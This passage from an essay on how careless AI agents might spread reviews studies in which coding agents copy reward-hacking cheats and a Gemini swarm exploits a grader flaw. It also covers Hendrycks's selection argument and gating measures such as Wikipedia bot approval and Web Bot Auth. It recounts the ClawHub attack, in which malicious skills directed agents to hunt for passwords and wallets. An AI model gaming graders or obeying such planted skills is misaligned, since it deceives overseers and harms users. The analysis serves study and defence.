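Agents can also learn to cheat from a weaker model. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they often cheated on programming tasks, then showed those models' work to 14 models without this training. After seeing five examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in about 73% of their submissions. The rate was 16% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.2% for GPT-5.5.

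In Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's models copied cheats and Anthropic's did not, so neither study supports a general ranking of the two companies. GPT-5.5 was also less reliable when its first attempt failed and it could try again, cheating in about 4 to 30% of cases, depending on whose code it had seen.

Hu and colleagues worked out when cheating grows as agents learn from each other. Suppose each agent sees k pieces of code that passed the tests. Let θ be the chance that it submits a successful cheat after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and let u be the chance that it passes honestly after seeing none. If a small fraction x of the passing code consists of cheats, an agent sees one with a probability of about kx. It then adds a new cheat with probability kθx, while agents add honest code at a rate of about u. In the next round, the fraction of cheats is roughly

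$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x_t$$

Cheating spreads if kθ/u is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1. Suppose each agent sees five examples (k = 5) and has a 10% chance of copying a single cheat (θ = 0.1). On an easy task that agents solve honestly 80% of the time (u = 0.8), kθ/u is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, so cheats become rarer each round. On a hard task that they solve honestly only 20% of the time, it is 2.5, so if 1% of the code starts out as cheats, 2.5% will be cheats a round later.

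Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of agents, each of which learned from the one before. Across all the tasks, genuine solutions generally diluted the cheats. But on hard tasks, cheating often persisted after the original cheater had left, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it increased. In those chains, the code also gained more comments justifying the cheat, and the comments became more persuasive.

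### One hundred agents and 71 problems

In these experiments, an agent lost nothing when a teammate cheated. Clark's AI newsletter, *Import AI 472*, describes a case where agents did lose out. It summarises Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements. The agents were instructed not to cheat. They could message each other and read every proof that the automatic grader had accepted. Once the grader accepted a proof, that problem disappeared from the list.

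After 57 minutes, the agents had solved 37 problems. One of them then found a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Nine agents used the flaw readily, five hesitated before joining in, 24 refused and tried to raise the alarm, and the remaining 62 never noticed it.

Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, but if all 34 late solutions were cheats, they made up 48% of the library of accepted proofs. An agent that judged its colleagues by the library would then have greatly overestimated how many of them cheated.

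Some of the five that switched saw false proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Others complained that cheaters kept taking problems they were still working on honestly. People in the AI race experiment likewise tended to copy an opponent's shortcut. But a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour, and DeepMind's researchers did not compare this run with one in which problems stayed available. The run is good evidence that such a cascade can happen, but one run isn't enough to show how often it does or which of these pressures caused this one.

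The 24 agents that refused could do little, because nobody was watching the channel for complaints and no agent could remove a false proof. This fits Vaid's finding that warnings mostly fail once the system has accepted a cheat.

### Does the habit last?

Agents in Vaid's experiments carried the habit of cheating to a new problem only within the same conversation. When the new record contained no cheat, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The underlying model didn't change, so the owner can remove the example by deleting the record and starting a new conversation.

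Copied behaviour could last longer if agents share a memory, as many working systems do, and Hu and colleagues found that cheating can also spread through shared memory. A developer might also train a new model on work that contains accepted cheats. Whether this would produce lasting misbehaviour is an open problem, according to Vaid. Until someone shows that it does, these experiments are much better evidence that careless behaviour spreads within a group than that careless agents become more common in general.

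### Hendrycks's case for selection

For adoption, the fullest argument is Hendrycks's in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It can be laid out in five steps:

1. Agents vary, because many organisations build them and give them different goals and constraints.
2. New agents resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs and imitate their rivals.
3. Some kinds of agent spread more than others.
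4. Agents with weaker constraints tend to be among those that spread, because they have more options. One that merely avoids getting caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and more.
5. Competition is strong enough to overwhelm attempts to hold this back, because companies that insist on careful agents lose to those that don't.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He is mainly concerned with systems more capable than people.

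Steps 1 to 3 are the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and they are easy to accept for AI. But they imply only that some traits will spread. They would also hold in a market where customers insisted on caution, so the pessimistic conclusion depends on steps 4 and 5.

An agent with more options does at least as well as a constrained one if it always judges correctly when to use them and nobody treats it differently for having them. But an agent that sometimes breaks the law will occasionally misjudge the risk. Other people may also refuse to deal with it, just as few employers would trust someone with the company bank account who promised only not to get caught stealing. If they do refuse, the constraint benefits the agent's owner.

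Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, which works better but is much harder to understand. This shows that they will give up a safety property for a large gain in ability. But the two kinds of system differed in far more than caution, so the shift is weak evidence about a choice between two equally able agents, only one of which asks before it spends money.

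### Who does the selecting?

Hammond and colleagues describe selection more broadly, as the result of developers, users and regulators choosing which models to use, copy or ban. They distinguish it from competition, which can occur even when agents cannot adapt. They think competition is most likely to favour aggressive or deceptive agents when it rewards agents for beating others, since one agent then gains when another loses.

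Hammond and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which selection gave different results for different models. Agents repeatedly decided whether to cooperate, and later generations could inherit the strategies of successful ones. Claude agents kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini agents often fell below 60%. These models are now old, but the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that selection always reduces cooperation. Hammond and colleagues add that researchers have paid relatively little attention to the bad traits that interactions between agents might select for.

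Hu and colleagues came close to measuring selection for careless agents. They had an AI manager assign each programming task to one of four agents, one of which had learned to cheat. The manager could see each agent's earlier code and how often it had passed the tests. For comparison, they replaced the cheater with a version of the same model that had not learned to cheat. Several of the models tested as managers chose the cheater more often than the honest version, even though they had been told to get tasks solved correctly.

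This could happen without the managers approving of cheating, because they trusted a score that the cheater had inflated. The researchers also tested an arrangement in which all four agents attempted the same task and another AI combined their work into a final answer. When an honest agent had also passed the tests, the final answer almost never contained a cheat. So the cheater's advantage may be largest on problems where honest agents tend to fail.

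A company that compares agents by tasks completed could make the same mistake as the managers. But the managers only assigned work in a small experiment. They did not buy, copy or retire agents, and they received no customer complaints about broken code.

### Dogs, aeroplanes and guard dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds became gentle and obedient, because people didn't breed from dogs that attacked them. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, since people decide which ones to develop, release and keep.

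Commercial competition doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, thanks to better engineering, regulation and passengers' concern for safety. An airline that neglects safety can lose its customers. Boudry and Friederich mention Pan Am, whose security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. They argue that nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

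Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to control than aircraft. Engineers don't understand how deep learning systems work nearly as well, and AI has so many uses that regulators can't anticipate every failure. An advanced system might also behave well only while people are deciding whether to keep it, but they reply that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so deception doesn't explain how selection made it selfish. They agree that Hendrycks's fears would be justified if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, which the paper calls "going feral".

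They also note that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", because some people breed dogs to fight. A guard dog can obey its owner and still bite the postman, and an owner might likewise keep an agent that follows every instruction, never loses a file and ignores every robots.txt file on the web. Domestication would then select for obedience to owners without protecting the websites that agents visit. The comparison with aviation works best when the customers who choose the product also suffer if it fails, as airline passengers do. Spam is the opposite case, because it harms people who never chose it.

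### An explicit model

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments where biologists and economists would use a formal model. Cowen didn't supply a model himself, but he wanted any such model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least for a while. He also wanted it to reflect that people can use contracts to give an AI a reason to do what they want, as employers do with employees.

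A very simple one can at least include people's choices. Suppose a less constrained agent saves its owner g dollars a month, because it never stops to ask. Each month it has a probability p of causing an accident that does D dollars of damage, and the owner bears a fraction s of that damage. The careful agent causes no accidents. An owner who knows all this will prefer the less constrained agent if

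$$g > s\,p\,D$$

Suppose a less constrained agent saves its owner $30 a month compared with a careful one, but has a 1% chance each month of causing $10,000 of damage, for an average of $100. If the owner bears all the damage, the careful agent is better for the owner by $70 a month. If strangers bear 80% of it, the less constrained agent costs its owner an average of $20 a month in damage and is better for the owner by $10. The two agents are equally good for the owner when the owner bears 30% of the damage.

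Suppose 90% of owners start with careful agents, and each month 5% of the owners who would be better off with the other kind switch to it. The careful share falls to 49% in a year if owners bear less than 30% of the damage, and rises to 95% if they bear more. So with the same agents, selection can favor either the careful or the careless ones, depending on who pays for accidents.

Boudry and Friederich expect regulation, liability and demand for safety to penalize whoever chooses carelessness. Hendrycks expects the gains from carelessness to outweigh these pressures. Contracts can help by making a developer or owner pay for more of the damage carelessness causes. A contract with the AI itself, as Cowen suggests, would also require the AI to want something that people could withhold.

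The model assumes that owners know the risk, but they may underestimate it if they go a long time without an accident, like the trading firms in the earlier example. The model also leaves out ability, which could easily matter more than anything it includes. Cowen's example of people choosing AIs that please them is their preference for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was simply a much better model.

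### Many agents, few models

Another objection is that there may be little variation for selection to act on. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can do it, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models. If a million agents run on three models, they may have only three basic attitudes to refusing requests or following rules.

It also means that a developer can change many agents at once. Suppose a company supplies the model for 400,000 agents and updates it to ask before every payment. All of those agents become more careful, though nobody has chosen one agent over another. In the Price equation, this change appears in the term for differences between an agent and its copies. A bad update could make them all less careful just as quickly. As long as a few companies supply the models for so many agents, their decisions could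 easily outweigh a slow drift in what users prefer.

Similar models may also fail together. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehaviour arising from an agent's situation "might dangerously correlate across instances" (running copies of the same model). Vaid's results suggest that if a thousand copies of GPT-5.6 Luna saw the same accepted cheat, more than 900 might copy it, while a thousand copies of Claude Opus 5.5 might all report the fault.

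But an agent's behavior depends on more than its model. One extra sentence about the grading was enough to make many copies of Luna cheat. Tools and permissions also matter, because an agent that can't send email can't send strangers unwanted messages that way, whatever model it uses.

So differences in configuration restore much of the variation that is lost when agents share a model. Configurations are also easy to copy, since instructions and settings are often text files. If people shared the settings that got the most work done, less constrained agents could spread without anybody training a new model. Careful settings could spread the same way, particularly if developers make them the default.

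### What owners do when an agent refuses

Selection against caution would require owners to react to it. Suppose an agent refuses to send a sales message to 5,000 strangers. Its owner might drop the idea, rephrase the request, loosen a setting or switch to another agent. Switching makes that kind of agent less common. Loosening a setting makes the agent less careful, but figures on agent sales wouldn't show the change. An owner who drops the idea may be glad the agent refused and trust it more afterwards.

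Anthropic's data on Claude Code shows many users loosening settings. It can't show how many people left because the agent asked for permission too often, since people who leave stop producing sessions to count. It also doesn't include anyone who chose a competitor from the start. OpenClaw's rapid growth is just as hard to interpret, because its users may have wanted an assistant that worked around the clock and cared little about how restrained it was.

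A better test would give similar groups of people two versions of an agent that differ only in how often they refuse or ask for confirmation, then compare how many people still used each one after several months. It would also need to measure accidents, since owners may value a cautious agent only after seeing the harm a careless one can do.

That would still cover only one product. To find out whether careful agents are becoming rarer overall, researchers would have to draw a new sample of working agents every few months, with their owners' settings intact, and give each sample the same tests. Vaid, Hu and colleagues, and DeepMind's researchers all studied teams they had set up themselves. Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 agents at one point in time. None of them tracked caution across a real population of agents.

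## Checking agents before they can act

Email systems and most websites let agents make contact first and deal with the bad ones afterwards. A gated environment checks agents before they can act. English Wikipedia, a long-running example, lets almost anyone edit its articles by hand but requires a bot to have approval for each task.

### How a bot gets permission to edit

Wikipedia's bot policy sets out the process:

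1. **Request.** The operator describes exactly what the bot will do and how often it will run, and shows that other editors want the task done. The bot needs its own account, which must name the operator.
2. **Trial.** A committee of experienced editors, the Bot Approvals Group, usually allows a short trial. The operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes, and other editors can comment.
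3. **Rate limit.** By convention, a bot makes at most 20 edits a minute unless it has explicit permission to go faster. Urgent tasks, such as undoing vandalism, can run faster than tasks that can wait.
4. **Withdrawal.** Any editor can ask for a new examination of an approved bot, which may end with the bot losing its approval. Administrators can block a bot that does something it has no approval for.

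The wait for approval varies widely. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes a bot called Addbot, whose operator applied on February 14, 2013 to have it remove redundant links. The group approved the task within two days, but this was the operator's 32nd request for the same bot, so the reviewers had plenty of experience with it. In spring 2024, another bot was still listed as in trial on Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval* page, though its operator had applied in March 2023.

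Delaying every bot equally would not be enough to help careful developers. Suppose one developer tests a bot for 30 days and then waits 10 days for approval, while another skips the tests and waits the same 10 days. The untested bot still arrives 30 days earlier. A check removes this head start if it includes the testing a careful developer would have done anyway. If both bots must pass the same 30-day trial, the second developer gains nothing by skipping private tests, and a bot that fails has to go back for repairs.

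The rate limit helps even if every bot passes. In the first section's example, ten less constrained agents made 20 contacts a day each and accounted for 69% of first encounters. If a limit held every agent to 2 contacts a day, those ten would make 20 of the 110 daily contacts, or 18%.

Wikipedia enforces its rules partly after the fact. Any administrator may block an unapproved bot, but somebody has to notice it first.

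### Approved bots that undo each other's edits

Approval also doesn't guarantee that bots will work well together. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) examined every edit in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. Over the decade, each bot on English Wikipedia undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times, while each person undid other people's edits an average of 3 times. Some pairs of bots undid each other's edits for years. However, bots edit far more than people do, and a smaller share of their edits undid others' work.

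Tsvetkova and colleagues blamed disagreements between Wikipedia bots on the lack of any formal way for bot owners to coordinate. Most of the disagreements involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Many editions began to get these links from a central database, Wikidata, in 2013, so the researchers believed the conflict had since ended.

Geiger and Halfaker doubted that most of it was conflict. Both were long-time Wikipedia editors who had worked for the foundation that runs the site. This gave them a reason to defend Wikipedia, but it also helped them understand what the bots were doing, and they published their data and code. They collected 924,945 cases of one bot undoing another's edit, from seven language editions between 2001 and 2016. In articles, the typical edit had stood for 62 days before another bot undid it, and the first bot did not respond to 94% of these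 reversals.

One of Geiger and Halfaker's examples concerns the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in its title, and another editor later removed them. Each time, a bot updated an old address that redirected readers to the article. The second bot restored what the first had changed, so the database shows one bot undoing another's edit, although both were doing the same job correctly. Work on redirects and language links made up about 96% of such cases in articles. They concluded that at most 4% of the cases were real conflicts, and probably about 0.5%.

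The real conflicts could still last a long time. Mathbot wrote links in a long form that FrescoBot kept shortening, and the two bots undid each other's work 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that AnomieBOT then restored, and the two reversed each other 396 times across 15 pages. When editors complained, CyberBot II's operator quickly switched it off and fixed the bug.

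A reviewer who examines one bot at a time could easily miss such problems, because each bot's task looks harmless by itself. A hundred bots form 4,950 pairs, too many to test by hand. But approval made the problems easier to fix, because editors knew whom to contact.

Approval probably works better against malicious bots, because a vandal would have to describe the bot's task, pass a trial and then stick to the approved task to avoid being blocked. But neither study measured how many malicious bots approval kept out.

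### A store that anyone could publish in

OpenClaw agents gain abilities from "skills", which are mostly written instructions. ClawHub, the public store for skills, began with a much weaker check than Wikipedia's. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a publisher needed only one file and an account more than a week old.

In late January 2026, the security company Koi began auditing the store, and on February 1 it disclosed a coordinated attack. By February 5, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts of their own skills to make them rank higher. Once installed, the skills had agents look for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The one-week wait had delayed every publisher equally but involved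 no testing, so an attacker could get past it by registering twelve accounts and waiting.

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious differ by a factor of more than 100. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports 335 malicious skills when the store held over 5,700, or about 6% if all 335 were present at once. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of over 800, roughly 20% of the store. It also describes a study of 98,380 skills from public registries that counted only confirmed malicious behaviour and found it in 157, or 0.16%. The 20% figure comes from one small store during an attack, so it is weak evidence about skills in general.

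By June, ClawHub was showing the results of three automated scanners. One used a language model, another searched the files for suspicious patterns, and the third, VirusTotal, combined the verdicts of many security tools. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that each scanner covered at least 97% of the store's 65,175 skills, but the three disagreed about 38% of the skills they all covered.

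To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and marked those with concerns serious enough for human review. The language-model scanner flagged an estimated 61% of these, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern search 22%. Even among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have sent about 24% for human review, though these were not necessarily malicious. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to archived copies, so the rates may not hold for the whole store.

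The scanners seem to have served more to flag malicious skills than to block them. The skills publicly listed in June included 210 that VirusTotal had labelled malicious. Users added little scrutiny, since 78% of skills had no stars or comments.

Reviewing every skill on ClawHub by hand would be expensive but possible. Between March 20 and June 22, the store grew by about 350 skills a day. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take 87 hours a day, or eleven full-time reviewers, not counting updates to existing skills. Geiger and Halfaker found 6,522 past and present bot accounts across all of Wikipedia's language editions, and ClawHub was adding that many skills every 19 days. A committee of volunteers could not keep up, but a company that earned money from the store might.

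### How a web agent signs its requests

No committee could review every agent that visits the open web. Sites can at least try to recognise whose agent is visiting, and a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would make this more reliable than checking names or IP addresses. It uses a pair of keys. A private key creates signatures, and the matching public key can check them but can't create them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the steps:

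1. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. When the agent requests a page, it signs a short piece of text containing the name of the site, the address of the operator's public key and an expiry time. It sends the signature with the request.
3. The site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody has changed the signed text or used a different key.
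4. The site applies its own policy. It might admit the agent, limit it to ten requests a minute or refuse it.

An impostor who copies an agent's name still can't create its signature. But someone who intercepts a signed request could reuse the signature on the same site until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend encrypting the connection and having signatures expire within 24 hours.

Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that a site can avoid delays by answering a request first and verifying the signature afterwards. If the signature is false, the site can penalise the sender's later requests.

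A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at a particular address signed the message. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It also doesn't show whether the agent is harmless. As with signed email, a spammer could sign everything, then switch to a new domain once sites start blocking the old one. If the address belongs to a well-known company, the site knows whom to hold responsible. Otherwise, the signature only lets the site recognize a party that has visited before.

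Even a well-known operator's agent may ignore a site's rules. Search Engine Journal reports that Google is testing these signatures with its user-directed agent, Google-Agent, but that the agent does not follow robots.txt. A site that has verified the agent as Google's must still block it to keep it out.

Adoption grew in 2026 but remained limited. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that OpenAI signs its agents' traffic, Amazon's service for running agents does so by default, and the network companies Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures. The directory still calls the protocol niche on the open web. Google announced in May that some of its agents were starting to sign requests, but it doesn't sign every request and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses. Shopify said the same month that it signs bots and agents, according to the security vendor CHEQ.

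Card networks are developing similar credentials for the checkout. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol both help merchants recognise approved shopping agents, and Visa's does so through signed web requests. These schemes can protect a merchant from an agent that has no right to use the card, but they don't test an agent's judgement, so one with a valid credential could still buy its owner a snowboard he already has.

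### Making someone answer for the agent

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose three additions that would tell other parties more about an agent. The first, identity binding, would link the agent to a legally accountable person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when needed, such as for legal action.

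The second is certification, in which a user, developer or outside auditor would vouch for specific facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without asking. The third is an agent ID, which would identify one running copy of an agent and link to its certificates. The ID has to describe the copy because owners can change an agent's settings. A certificate for Claude Code in general would not show that one user had turned off every permission prompt.

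Certification addresses caution more directly than a signature does. Other agents could refuse to deal with an agent that lacked certain safeguards, just as browsers warn people about websites without a secure connection. A developer who spent three months on testing could then get some credit for it. But a certificate is only as reliable as the inspection it is based on, and if ClawHub's scanners had done the inspecting, many of the skills that worried human reviewers would have been certified.

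A deposit could make a promise more credible. The publisher of a skill would pay a sum d in advance and lose it if the skill proved malicious. If a malicious skill earns its publisher m and the store catches it with probability q, publishing it pays only if

$$m > q\,d$$

A $50 deposit per skill would have required the ClawHub attackers to put up $59,200 for their 1,184 skills. If a scanner had caught 61% of them, the attackers would have lost about $36,000. But the language-model scanner also flagged about 19% of the skills that Xiong and Zhang's reviewers thought were fine. If a flag alone were enough to forfeit the deposit, honest publishers would lose more than $9 per skill on average, so a person would have to confirm each flag before the store kept a deposit.

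Liability has a similar effect without an advance payment, provided that victims can find the owner. In the previous section's example, a less constrained agent saved its owner $30 a month but caused an average of $100 a month in damage. If the law makes owners pay for all the damage but victims can identify the owner only 20% of the time, the owner pays an average of $20 a month and still saves $10 by choosing the less constrained agent. If identity binding raised that share to 40%, the average payment would be $40, and the more constrained agent would be cheaper for the owner.

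*Virtual Agent Economies* considers a broader kind of gate, asking how separate an agent market should be from the human economy. Sealing off the market would limit the damage its failures could do outside, but it would also make the market less useful, since agents inside couldn't make everyday purchases for people, such as ordering lunch.

Few of these rules bind anyone yet. Wikipedia's bot policy is in force on English Wikipedia, and the Market Access Rule requires American brokers to check every order, including any that an AI agent places. Web Bot Auth is a draft that nobody has to use, though an internet standards group adopted it as a basis for further work in September 2026. Chan and colleagues' plans for identity binding, certificates and agent IDs are research proposals.

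### Who controls the gate

Checking agents before they can act gives power to whoever runs the check, and that may be a competitor of the agents being checked. Amazon has its own reasons to keep other companies' shopping agents out of its store, and proof of identity would make those agents easier to exclude. Wikipedia's reviewers have much less of a conflict of interest, since the site doesn't sell anything that the bots compete with. Bot operators can also appeal if the reviewers turn them down.

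Checks also tend to favour large companies. A $50 deposit per skill would be trivial for Google, but a student with ten skills would need $500. Crawlbase, which sells web-scraping tools, warns that access is splitting into one lane for signed agents and another for unsigned ones. It points out that on July 1, 2025, Cloudflare began accepting signatures, blocking AI crawlers by default, and testing a way to charge them for access.

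Crawlbase has an interest in keeping sites open to scrapers. The signature is not much of a barrier, because anyone with a website can publish a key. It is harder for a small developer to persuade sites to trust an unfamiliar name. Meunier and Major also say that a missing signature is not evidence against the sender, because most requests don't carry one. Sites can ignore that advice and block all unsigned agents.

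Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, 2025) worry about who will control the agents that are let in. They expect that, by default, the first successful agents will belong to companies that already dominate search, shopping and communication, or to AI companies that hope to replace them. Those companies have the users and the data, and they need a return on their investment in AI. A shopping agent from such a company might favour products whose sellers pay for advertising. Its user would also find it hard to switch, because a new agent would have to relearn years of habits and preferences.

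They argue instead for "agent advocates", which would act only for their users and could run on the users' own computers or in an encrypted private cloud. To make this possible, they want wide public access to computing power and capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for safety and for connecting services, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. These proposals allow gates if the gates' rules are open and independent agents can meet them.

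Kapoor and colleagues argue from incentives and don't measure how existing agents treat their users. An agent that is loyal to its user also may not be careful with anyone else. One of their examples is an agent that fetches content from a platform and shows it to the user without targeted advertising. The user may be delighted, but publishers object to this kind of visit. Independent agents would also be harder to correct, since no company can make people update software at home.

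Identity checks could be especially awkward for people who run their own agents. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person makes that person easy to track, and suggest using keys that represent a company or a role instead. A company with a million users can sign all their requests with one key, without revealing who sent each one. Someone running a private agent at home has no other users' requests to hide theirs among. Sharing a key with strangers would give them some privacy, but one careless user could then get everyone blocked.

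Chan and colleagues acknowledge that losing anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowing. An employee who uses an agent to send documents to a journalist might not trust an intermediary to keep their identity secret, particularly if a court can demand it. A partial solution is a credential that proves only that the agent acts for a real person. This would make it harder to create a thousand fake customers, but someone harmed by an agent would still need another way to find the person responsible.

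Gates may also divert unapproved agents to recipients without gates. Suppose half of the 1,000 recipients in the first section's example install gates that admit only the cautious agents. If the less constrained agents redirect all their contacts to the 500 recipients without gates, those recipients get 200 contacts a day from less constrained agents and 45 from cautious ones. The less constrained agents' share of those contacts rises from 69% to 82%. If they instead stop contacting the gated recipients and don't contact the others more often, their share stays at 69%.

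Gates would reduce total contacts from less constrained agents only if the blocked agents couldn't turn to other targets. An attacker with a list of targets may move on to the next one, while an assistant trying to book a table at a particular restaurant can't substitute another. Those left without a gate would probably be individuals and small organisations, much like the small email domains that received Storm's spam with no effective filter.
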